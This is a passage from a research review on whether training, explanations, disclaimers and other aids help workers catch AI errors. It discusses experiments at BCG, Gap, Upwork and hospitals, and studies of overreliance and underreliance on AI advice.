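Conditions in the simulation were also unusually favourable. The students had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid, and had to pass a test to take part. They could verify most diagnoses by clicking on two to four readings. A new payroll clerk may lack both that skill and such quick access to the facts. The experiments also focused on how often people checked and whether they followed wrong diagnoses, so they provide little evidence on whether experiencing the aid's failures makes people reject correct diagnoses.

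### Showing people their own mistakes

Practice with feedback can also correct people's views of their own accuracy. This might help because Caplin and colleagues found, in a study of age estimates, that people who judge their own accuracy better gain more from AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial of this kind with 249 online participants. Everyone answered six difficult logic questions, then four more, then another six. They answered each question alone before seeing advice from an AI system, which was right on four questions in each set of six. For about half of the participants, the middle four questions were the tutorial, which showed them the right answer to each question and explained any mistake they had made.

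After the tutorial, people judged their own scores more accurately. Among the 87 who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But on the second set, the answers of people who had taken the tutorial were not significantly more accurate than those of people who hadn't, and the two groups' reliance on the AI did not differ significantly.

He and colleagues suspect that two opposite effects cancelled out. People who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51% correct, which was not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made this group feel superior to the AI. However, the group switched to the AI's answer about as often as before, in 47% and 48% of disagreements.

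Chance is a simpler explanation for much of this. People who get lucky on the first set seem to have underestimated themselves, those who get unlucky seem to have overestimated themselves, and unusually high or low scores tend to move closer to average on a second attempt. The same effect could explain part of the improvement in self-assessment, because the researchers looked only at people who had misjudged themselves the first time. The comparison between people with and without the tutorial avoids this problem, and it showed no benefit for reliance.

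### What happens when errors become rarer?

GPT-4o had one maths topic worth teaching and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which suggests that better models leave less for this kind of lesson to cover. But accuracy isn't the only factor, since Stringham and colleagues found between four and seven such topics for three Claude models on the same problems. All of these models are now old, so lessons on their errors would be out of date.

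Fewer errors also mean lower error ratios, which changes what a guideline should recommend. Suppose the payroll office gets a better chatbot that makes 4 mistakes in 200 questions instead of 20. Two of the 4 are among the 30 questions about new tax thresholds. Coverage is still 50%, but the error ratio has dropped from 0.67 to 0.07. A clerk who stopped using the chatbot for those questions would lose 28 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones.

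Checking those answers would make more sense than rejecting them. If r is the error ratio, the average number of answers a clerk has to check for each error is

checks per error = (1 + r) ÷ r

Checking only the chatbot's answers about the new thresholds takes 15 checks per error, compared with 50 for checking every answer, so knowing the pattern still makes checking more than three times as efficient. Teaching staff about failure patterns can therefore remain useful when errors are rare, provided that the errors stay concentrated in tasks staff can recognise. If the four errors were spread evenly over every kind of question, knowing where they had occurred would not help the clerk.

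Rare errors are also harder to find. Two mistakes about tax thresholds could easily be a coincidence, and at this error rate the office would need to test about 1,000 questions to collect 20 wrong answers. Few small employers could do that for every tool they use, but a supplier or an industry body could do it once for many employers, at least for common tasks.

Practice on seeded errors doesn't depend on patterns in the same way. A clerk who asks the better chatbot ten questions a day would see a wrong answer about once a week, and might not recognise it. A trainer can show several in an hour and reveal each one afterwards. In the Berlin experiments, even one or two failures made students check more carefully, but only for the kind of failure they had experienced. An exercise for an office whose chatbot makes scattered mistakes would therefore need several kinds of error, such as wrong figures,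 missing items and invented sources, along with plenty of correct answers.

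## What happens when employees are trained at work?

Experiments with workers provide little evidence that training helps them catch AI errors. In the most direct test, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Those who had half an hour of training were correct less often than those who used GPT-4 without training, though the difference could be due to chance. Other workplace experiments have instead measured document quality, speed or how often people follow AI advice. Working conditions also limit what a course can achieve. In one experiment, workers rejected good advice more often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

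### A problem that GPT-4 got wrong

BCG ran its experiment in 2023 with academics from Harvard and other universities. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) gives the firm's account of it. The 758 participants were junior consultants from around the world who had volunteered.

About half of them (373) had to advise the chief executive of an invented clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions and the material. Consultants could still find the right answer by reading the interviews carefully or by guiding GPT-4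 through the reasoning.

The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. The training explained good ways of using GPT-4, demonstrated them on a sample task, and let consultants try GPT-4 on a task they had just done without it. It also covered the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems, with an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and a warning not to rely on it heavily for such tasks.

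The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and then in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard D^3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

| | No AI | GPT-4, no training | GPT-4 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

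This experiment comes close to a seeded-error test, because anyone who used GPT-4 in the obvious way got a wrong answer. But each consultant faced only one such problem, with no right answers mixed in, so we can't tell better judgment from general suspicion. About 15% of the consultants without AI also chose the wrong brand, so some of the mistakes had nothing to do with AI.

Being good at the job gave only partial protection. Candelon and colleagues report that consultants who had done best on an earlier task without AI still performed 17% worse with GPT-4, compared with 23% worse for consultants overall. The consultants had a reason to try, because their performance counted towards their annual bonuses. Many told the researchers afterwards that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing.

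### Did the training do harm?

Trained consultants were correct 10.6 percentage points less often than untrained consultants who also used GPT-4. This difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = .082), and the p-value stayed between .08 and .10 after adjusting for earlier performance and other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22 points worse to 1 point better, so the experiment doesn't establish that training made consultants worse.

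That interval also makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for this training and this problem. The Estonian trial of a four-minute text was too small to rule out a large fall in overreliance. The BCG trial had about 120 people in each group, and its training included an explicit warning about the type of task that came next.

The difference in time is more reliable. Trained consultants finished almost five minutes sooner than untrained consultants who also used GPT-4 (p = .022). They were probably not short of time, since consultants without AI spent 12 minutes longer on the same problem. Training may have made them more efficient, or they may have checked less. But training that made people more vigilant would not normally lead them to finish faster and make more mistakes.

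Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, which could explain the result. They add that the result doesn't mean all training is ineffective.

A simpler explanation, suggested by the other half of the experiment, is that training led consultants to make fuller use of GPT-4 in both halves. That would have helped where its output was good and hurt where it was bad. In signal detection terms, trained consultants would have been more ready to accept output but no better at discriminating good output from bad. In the other half, 385 consultants did tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch. On a 10-point scale, the quality of their work averaged 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 after training, a small but statistically significant gain from training (p = .014). The explanation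 remains an interpretation, because different people did the two kinds of task and only the problem-solving group received the warning about pitfalls.

Graders who did not know which brand was right scored the recommendations for coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjustment for other differences. A manager reviewing such a recommendation would have less reason to suspect a mistake.

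Harvard D^3 concludes that leaders should train people to exercise judgment and not to mistake polished output for sound reasoning. That aim is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how to achieve it. Its training already warned consultants about GPT-4's reasoning, and they still did no better.

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and much stronger models are now available. The clothing problem is therefore a poor guide to what AI gets wrong today. It is better evidence of how trained professionals respond to a persuasive wrong answer, although a single problem can't show how general that response is.

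### Thought partner or software tool?

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training at Gap Inc., an American clothing retailer. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI tool in the experiment. The 388 participants were full-time employees with Copilot licences, from areas including supply chain, marketing, finance and human resources. More than half were managers or directors.

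One group had standard training on Copilot's features and basic prompts. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", similar to a smart intern, instead of a search engine, and practised improving its answers over several rounds of conversation. Each employee then used Copilot to write a response to three concerns about AI at Gap: data privacy, job losses and energy use. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, graded the responses out of 20.

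| | Feature training | Thought-partner training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Employees who produced a document | 123 | 87 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Documents with full marks | 76 (61.8%) | 67 (77.0%) |

In the planned test of quality, average scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training (p = .223). But 68% of all the documents had full marks, which left little room for a difference. Farach and colleagues then compared the share of documents with full marks in each group and found a significant advantage for thought-partner training (p = .022).

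They chose that comparison after seeing that the scores had bunched at the top, and they had not publicly registered their planned analyses in advance. The grading was also generous. Human graders gave a sample of the documents an average score of 11.8.

The uneven dropout is a bigger problem. Of all employees assigned to feature training, 39% produced a full-mark document, compared with 35% of those assigned to thought-partner training. The apparent advantage therefore depends on who stayed to finish. Farach and colleagues estimate that, depending on who dropped out, the true effect on full marks could be anywhere from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 31. Time of day may also have mattered, because all the feature training took place in the morning and all the thought-partner training in the afternoon.

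The experiment did not measure whether employees caught errors. The grading covered how well they understood the problem, their strategies for communicating inside and outside the company, and how complete the response was. A document could score well on all of these while repeating a false claim from Copilot about energy use. The two metaphors in the training could even have opposite effects on checking, since people expect to correct an intern's work but may defer to a partner. The experiment also had no untrained group, so the results can't show whether either course was better than no training.

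### Skill at prompting and checking

A course that taught people to question and verify AI output might do better than one about features or attitudes. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) argues that the gains from AI depend on "AI interaction competence", the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the output, and refine it over several attempts.

Anand and Idan present their participants as comparable to early-career knowledge workers, but all 179 were students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering. They had three days to learn how language models work, studying for at least three hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to study with ChatGPT only, or with any resources except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for the others. (More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT,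 20 against 9, and the comparison includes only those who took the exam.)

Students with more interaction competence gained more from access to ChatGPT, while students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not. The link with interaction competence is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised only access to ChatGPT and didn't teach the skill to anyone. Skilled students may also have been more motivated or better at studying on their own. If so, a course in prompting and verification would not give other students the same advantage.

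It is also unclear how Anand and Idan measured interaction competence. They describe a survey in which students rated their own competence, but in the results section they write that they did not ask students to assess it and instead inferred it from behaviour. The difference matters because Verí found that people's ratings of their own AI literacy are barely related to their tested knowledge.

The researchers randomly assigned some study aids to beginners in the ChatGPT group. Those who received a roadmap of the topics to learn averaged 45% on the exam, against 38% for beginners without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their scores also varied less. An extra hour of study each day made no difference. A roadmap may help students ask ChatGPT about the right subjects, but it doesn't teach them to recognise a wrong answer.

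Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting, verifying and combining AI output. Their experiment didn't include such training. It measured what students had learned, so it can't show how often they believed false answers from ChatGPT.

### Does training raise confidence faster than vigilance?

Workplace AI training may make people use AI more, and feel more confident about it, before it makes them better at noticing errors. A new user can get an impressive result within minutes of learning to write a better prompt, but learning to spot errors could take longer if they are rare and go unnoticed.

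The BCG results are consistent with this argument but don't confirm it. Trained consultants worked faster and wrote more coherent recommendations, but were no more likely to choose the right brand. But 99% of consultants with access to GPT-4 used it, so training could hardly have increased the number of users. The role of overconfidence is still a conjecture.

At Gap, employees' willingness to explore and experiment with AI rose by 0.26 points on a 5-point scale during the thought-partner session, but barely changed in the other group. However, the thought-partner group had just finished a frustrating exercise with Copilot and began the session with lower opinions of AI. Farach and colleagues think the rise was probably a recovery from that exercise. They didn't measure vigilance, so we can't tell from their results whether it grows faster or slower than willingness to experiment.

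Lessons that focus on AI's limits can have the opposite effect. The Estonian students became more likely to reject ChatGPT's correct answers, and the Australian adults who watched an animation about health questions trusted ChatGPT less. A course's emphasis may therefore matter more than any general tendency of training to build confidence. Teaching people to get more out of AI could make them more willing to accept its output, and warnings could make them more willing to reject it, but neither change would make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

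Greater use can also cancel out a real improvement in judgment. The number of wrong answers that get through is

errors accepted = answers received × share that are wrong × overreliance rate

Suppose a payroll clerk gets 10 answers a week from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, or 0.6 errors a week. After a course, the clerk accepts only 40% of wrong answers but also finds more uses for the chatbot and gets 25 answers a week, so accepted errors rise to 1.0 a week. The course has reduced overreliance by a third, but the payroll office has more mistakes from AI. It may still have been worthwhile, because the clerk also gets 22.5 right answers a week instead of 9, and some of the new uses may replace work in which the clerk made mistakes without AI.

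An employer could check the argument by giving staff a seeded-error test before and after a course, and also recording how much they use AI and how confident they are. None of the workplace experiments described here measured all three.

### Call centres, benefits offices and warehouses

Evidence from front-line jobs is mostly about speed and service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In one of the five groups compared, agents who used AI responded about 12% faster. In another, they responded about 9% more slowly, and the share of customers who soon got in touch again rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

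Repeat contacts could mean that customers received wrong answers, but customers also come back when a correct answer was unclear or when they have another question. To distinguish these causes, a company would have to check a sample of the conversations and record what the AI suggested and what the agent did with the suggestion.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which describes another experiment in Alibaba's customer service, cites a large field experiment on warehouse workers' discretion to adjust an algorithm's instructions. In warehouses too, counting how often workers depart from instructions reveals overreliance only if someone also knows which instructions were wrong, for example because a box did not fit the order.

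*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food benefits in the United States, describes a randomised trial which found that chatbots can help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots are accurate. Accuracy matters because a family could lose its benefits if a caseworker passes on a wrong answer about eligibility. The finding is about help from a chatbot, not the effect of training caseworkers to use one.

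None of these results shows whether training helps front-line staff catch AI errors. The experiments at BCG and Gap did not include care work or shop-floor tasks, so their results may not apply to front-line jobs. A caseworker can often compare an answer with a written rule, which is easier than working out from interviews which brand a company should invest in. But a call-centre agent with a customer waiting may have only seconds to check an answer.

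Seeded-error tests would be fairly easy to build for some of these jobs. A benefits office, for example, could take 40 questions from past cases, each with a chatbot's answer, and make eight of the answers wrong.

### Time and workload

Staff who have been taught to check AI output still need time to do it. Suppose a payroll clerk receives 60 AI answers a day and needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take three hours a day. If one answer in 50 is wrong, the clerk would spend an average of two and a half hours for each error found, even if the checks caught every error. Unless the employer reduces the clerk's other work, the clerk will have to skip some checks, however good the course was.

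The experiment at Gap shows that a procedure can fail badly when people can't carry it out. Before the individual writing task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI. Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript.

Of the 165 employees in the second group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, only 37 followed the procedure. Another 51 met their partner but didn't use Copilot together, and 77 couldn't meet. About 27% of the pairs in this group produced no document, compared with 4% of the pairs who chose their own way of working. The documents they did produce scored lower, at 10.7 out of 22 compared with 15.6 for the other pairs. Some of that gap may come from the time of day and from the AI grader's preference for longer documents.

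That procedure was meant to improve collaboration, not to catch errors, but an instruction such as "ask a colleague to confirm every figure" could fail for the same reason if the colleague is busy. Employers can test a checking procedure on a normal working day before they build a course around it.

### How colleagues judge AI use

Staff may also ignore what they have learned because of how applying it would make them look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The freelancers had experience in data labelling or similar work, and the task was a normal paid job for them.

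Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". For each image, they chose a category and then saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could keep their own answer or switch. A human resources specialist then evaluated the workers, and those with better evaluations were more likely to get another job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this in advance.

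| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers followed the AI less when others could see how much they relied on it, and their final answers got worse. This happened even though they knew the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate each worker would be on the same task. The workers didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to follow. Almog calculates that making their reliance visible reduced their gains from the AI about as much as ignoring a random 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have followed.

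Almog explains the behaviour with a simple rule. A worker switches to the AI's answer when

confidence in own answer ≤ AI's reliability − perceived penalty for relying on AI

If the AI is right 85% of the time and there is no penalty, a worker who is 80% sure should switch. If the worker feels that being seen to rely on AI is as bad as losing 10 points of accuracy, the threshold falls to 75%, and the same worker keeps the less reliable answer. (The rule is a simplification, because it treats the AI as equally reliable on every image.)

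A good course could improve a worker's estimate of the AI's reliability, and perhaps of their own. The perceived penalty for using AI depends on managers and colleagues, and could be negative in a company that praises staff for heavy use. The rule then predicts overreliance, because workers would accept AI answers even when they had more confidence in their own. Almog's experiment did not test that situation.

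Workers who learned that the specialist had already received assurances about their good record on Upwork still relied on the AI less. Their fear of being judged for relying on it had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate others, they marked people down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate colleagues. When workers were asked what public feedback about them should emphasise, 25.8% of those who expected it to mention their AI use chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the others.

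Labelling images is a narrow task, and freelancers on a 30-minute job have no lasting relationship with their evaluator. Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary workplaces, where evaluation criteria are vaguer. That is plausible, but colleagues who know each other well may care less about such signals.

The experiment did not include training, but it suggests a risk for employers who warn staff about overreliance while tracking how often each person accepts AI output. Staff could reject more output, including correct answers, to look independent. An employer could instead judge people on the accuracy of their finished work, or occasionally plant errors in a practice queue and reward those who catch them without rejecting correct answers.

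## Do explanations, warnings and confidence signals help people catch errors?

Some aids shown while people are deciding lead them to accept fewer wrong AI answers, but several also seem to make them reject more right ones. Explanations have often made AI output more convincing without helping people judge it. They worked best in an experiment where people could see from the explanation that the answer was wrong. The evidence is better for having people think before they see the AI's answer, but this takes time and did not make people more accurate overall.

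A point-of-use aid is a warning, delay, confidence signal or similar prompt that a person sees while deciding. These aids reach staff who have never taken a course, and some can respond to the particular answer on the screen, which a course can't do.

### How each aid could help or mislead

The main kinds of aid work differently. Here is how each might look to a payroll clerk who asks a chatbot for a tax threshold.

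| Aid | What the clerk sees | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The chatbot's reasons for the figure | A faulty step may reveal a wrong figure | Fluent reasons can make a wrong figure more convincing |
| Link to evidence | A link to the official tax table | The clerk can compare the figure with the source | The clerk may trust the figure because it has a link, without opening it |
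| Confidence signal | "90% certain", or a green light | The clerk can spend time on the doubtful answers | The clerk may not check a wrong answer that has a green light |
| Disclaimer | A reminder to verify, next to every answer | It may prompt a check the clerk would have skipped | It is the same for right and wrong answers, so the clerk may doubt all of them or ignore it |
| Answer-first design | A box for the clerk's own figure, before the chatbot's appears | If the two figures differ, at least one is wrong | The clerk may cling to a wrong first answer |

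These aids help with different steps in catching an error. A disclaimer warns the clerk to expect mistakes. A confidence signal or a disagreement can help the clerk pick out a particular answer to check. A link to the tax table makes checking easier.

### Written reasons can persuade without informing

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. Each person completed several rounds of 20 items, one without AI and each of the others with a different form of AI help.

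| What participants saw | Tutors: overreliance | Tutors: underreliance | Online participants: overreliance | Online participants: underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75.0% | 15.6% | 79.7% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 65.4% | 20.2% | 79.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlights | 71.8% | 16.0% | 83.9% | 8.3% |

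In the two groups combined, written reasoning increased overreliance and reduced underreliance (p = .004 for each) but did not significantly affect accuracy. Highlighting the relevant phrases did not significantly affect overreliance or underreliance.

Written reasoning therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's verdicts, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For tutors, the averages in the table give a d′ (the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones) of about 0.41 with the verdict alone and 0.34 with written reasoning. Their c (the tendency to accept or reject verdicts overall) fell from about −0.62 to −0.84, a shift towards accepting. Both measures also fell for the online participants.

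Being easier to persuade can help when the AI is usually right. Here it was right on 16 of every 20 items, so tutors who saw written reasoning accepted about 0.4 more wrong verdicts per round but rejected about 0.8 fewer right ones. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in acceptance rates would have done more harm than good. Participants also took longer with written reasoning, spending about 10 to 12 seconds on each item, compared with 6 or 7 seconds with the verdict alone.

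The tutors overrelied less than the online participants, but they seem to have been more sceptical of the AI in general rather than better at spotting its mistakes. They also rejected more of its correct verdicts, and were less accurate than the online participants when both had AI help. Greater skill at the task doesn't seem to explain the difference, because without AI the two groups did about equally well (70% correct for tutors, 71% for online participants). Chen and colleagues also interpret the tutors' behaviour as scepticism or confidence in their own expertise.

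### Explanations did not rescue clinicians from a biased model

People may follow an AI system even when an explanation shows that it is using the wrong information. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial, published in JAMA in 2023, of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

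Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they had predictions and explanations from a standard model, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not undo this drop. The biased model's explanations showed that it used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

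These clinicians knew far more about lungs than a typical office worker knows about the topic of a chatbot's answer, so lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole reason. Also, a clinician who notices from such an explanation that the model was looking at bone density has a reason to ignore its prediction, but still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

### Did step-by-step reasoning help radiologists?

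A newer experiment with a language model seems more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

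Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (p = .040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors.

The figures on wrong advice don't support that explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time when shown step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when shown the diagnosis alone. If the reasoning helped, it was probably by making right diagnoses more convincing or giving radiologists useful information, not by exposing wrong diagnoses.

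Part of the gain may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one extra correct case could add up to 5 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it had no significant effect among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

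Radiologists did worst on wrong advice when it came as a list of five diagnoses. Doctors use such lists to keep other possibilities in mind, but the radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list 63% of the time when its explanation was right and 80% of the time when the explanation was also wrong. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower on the list. Each format gave wrong advice on different cases, some of which may have been harder, so the differences between formats may partly reflect the cases.

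Visual explanations have also added little. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Also showing them which parts of the scan had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further improvement was not significant.

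Raees and Papangelis found a similar overall pattern in their review of 22 experiments. They list two common types of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: showing people similar examples, and showing which features of a case influenced the AI. Displaying the AI's uncertainty also had no effect. The methods they list as helpful include making people think harder before deciding and offering a second opinion. Each entry rests on only one to three studies, mostly with online participants or other lay people, so the list is a rough guide.

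### When explanations make checking cheaper

The best case for explanations is that researchers have mostly tested ones that don't save people any work. Someone who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from an explanation that takes as long to read. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the trouble. A simplified version of this idea is that a person checks an answer when

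chance the AI is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot gives a payroll clerk a wrong tax threshold once in 20 answers, and each error takes the payroll office an hour to fix. Checks that catch these errors save an average of three minutes per answer, so the clerk loses time if each check takes five minutes. If a good explanation cuts the check to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile, even though neither the clerk's attitude to AI nor the chatbot's accuracy has changed.

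Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 American online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

Drawing the route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone. Participants also became more accurate on those mazes, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions.

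The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants received the route in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In a small follow-up with 15 participants, the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, and no one accepted a wrong answer.

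In another study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. This suggests that staff will check more if accuracy matters to them personally, but the study paid people to solve mazes, and workplace incentives such as performance reviews may work differently.

Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations, because a route that goes through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong, or at least that the AI has not found a valid way to it. The biased model's explanations in the JAMA trial could not prove a diagnosis wrong, because a patient can have pneumonia even if the model's diagnosis was based on the wrong evidence. Most chatbot explanations are closer to the medical example. An explanation of why a tax threshold is £12,000 may contain no visible contradiction even if the figure is out of date.

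Drawing the blue route also required information about where the AI had broken the rules, and a system with that information could usually avoid suggesting the route. The result shows that people will reject an answer when they can plainly see that it is wrong, but it doesn't provide a way to make errors visible in ordinary text.

Some office tasks allow explanations that are easy to check. A chatbot that totals a column of expenses can list each amount next to the receipt it came from, and a contract summary can quote the clause behind each statement. The worker can then check the amounts against the receipts, or the statements against the clauses, instead of judging whether an argument sounds right.

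### Do people use evidence if they have it?

Links to sources can make checking easier only if people open them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that in earlier studies of AI answers with links, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked on any. In one of those studies, answers with sources still reduced overreliance, although people rarely read the sources. Just seeing a reputable name may therefore affect trust, which is a danger if a chatbot cites a reputable source for a false claim.

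Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents for each claim one click away in the same window. Their 208 online participants, from six English-speaking countries, judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one about whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

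With the documents readily available, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. They accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they accepted the AI's verdicts.

People checked less when they had an explanation to read. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Checking less didn't detectably increase overreliance, but the explanations summarised or quoted the same documents, and the researchers had edited them for quality. Staff who read a live chatbot's unedited summary instead of the source might not do as well.

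The experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance, because every group had it. It suggests that click rates in earlier studies were low partly because checking sources was inconvenient. The task also focused more on evidence than most office work does. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim, and a clerk with 60 answers to get through would probably open fewer documents.

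People can also misjudge a document they have in front of them. When the researchers removed the names of the sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility. An office clerk could follow a link to a genuine government table and still accept a wrong threshold because the table is for last year.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Many chatbots display a permanent reminder that they make mistakes. In an online experiment with 400 Americans, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two aids that were more elaborate. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers.

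One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with highlighting on the words that GPT-4o had generated with lower confidence. A fourth received an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so they had to work out the last step. On the LSAT questions, half of the advice was wrong.

| LSAT questions | Advice alone | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Hidden answer |
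|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Underreliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| c | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

These rates leave out cases where participants had already chosen the same answer as GPT-4o. The d′ and c values are calculated from the rates.

Highlighting and hidden answers both significantly reduced overreliance, but underreliance rose non-significantly in both groups. The rise in c suggests that people mostly became more reluctant to accept any advice. Overreliance and underreliance both fell with the disclaimer. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the ratio of the two acceptance rates, and only the disclaimer significantly improved it (p = .04).

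The simplest aid is unlikely to be the best one, because the same line of text appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it gave no clue which was which. It may have prompted some people to reread the argument. Chance is another good explanation. The researchers compared that ratio 12 times across the two tasks, and this was the only result below .05. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, because comparisons with no difference have a p-value of about .5. A two-sided test would give roughly .08 for this result.

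The disclaimer's advantage didn't carry over to the jar task, where none of the aids significantly improved the ratio. Hiding the answer changed both overreliance and underreliance the most. When any movement towards the advice counted as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57%, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. Participants had to finish a calculation to find out what GPT-4o recommended, and some apparently didn't.

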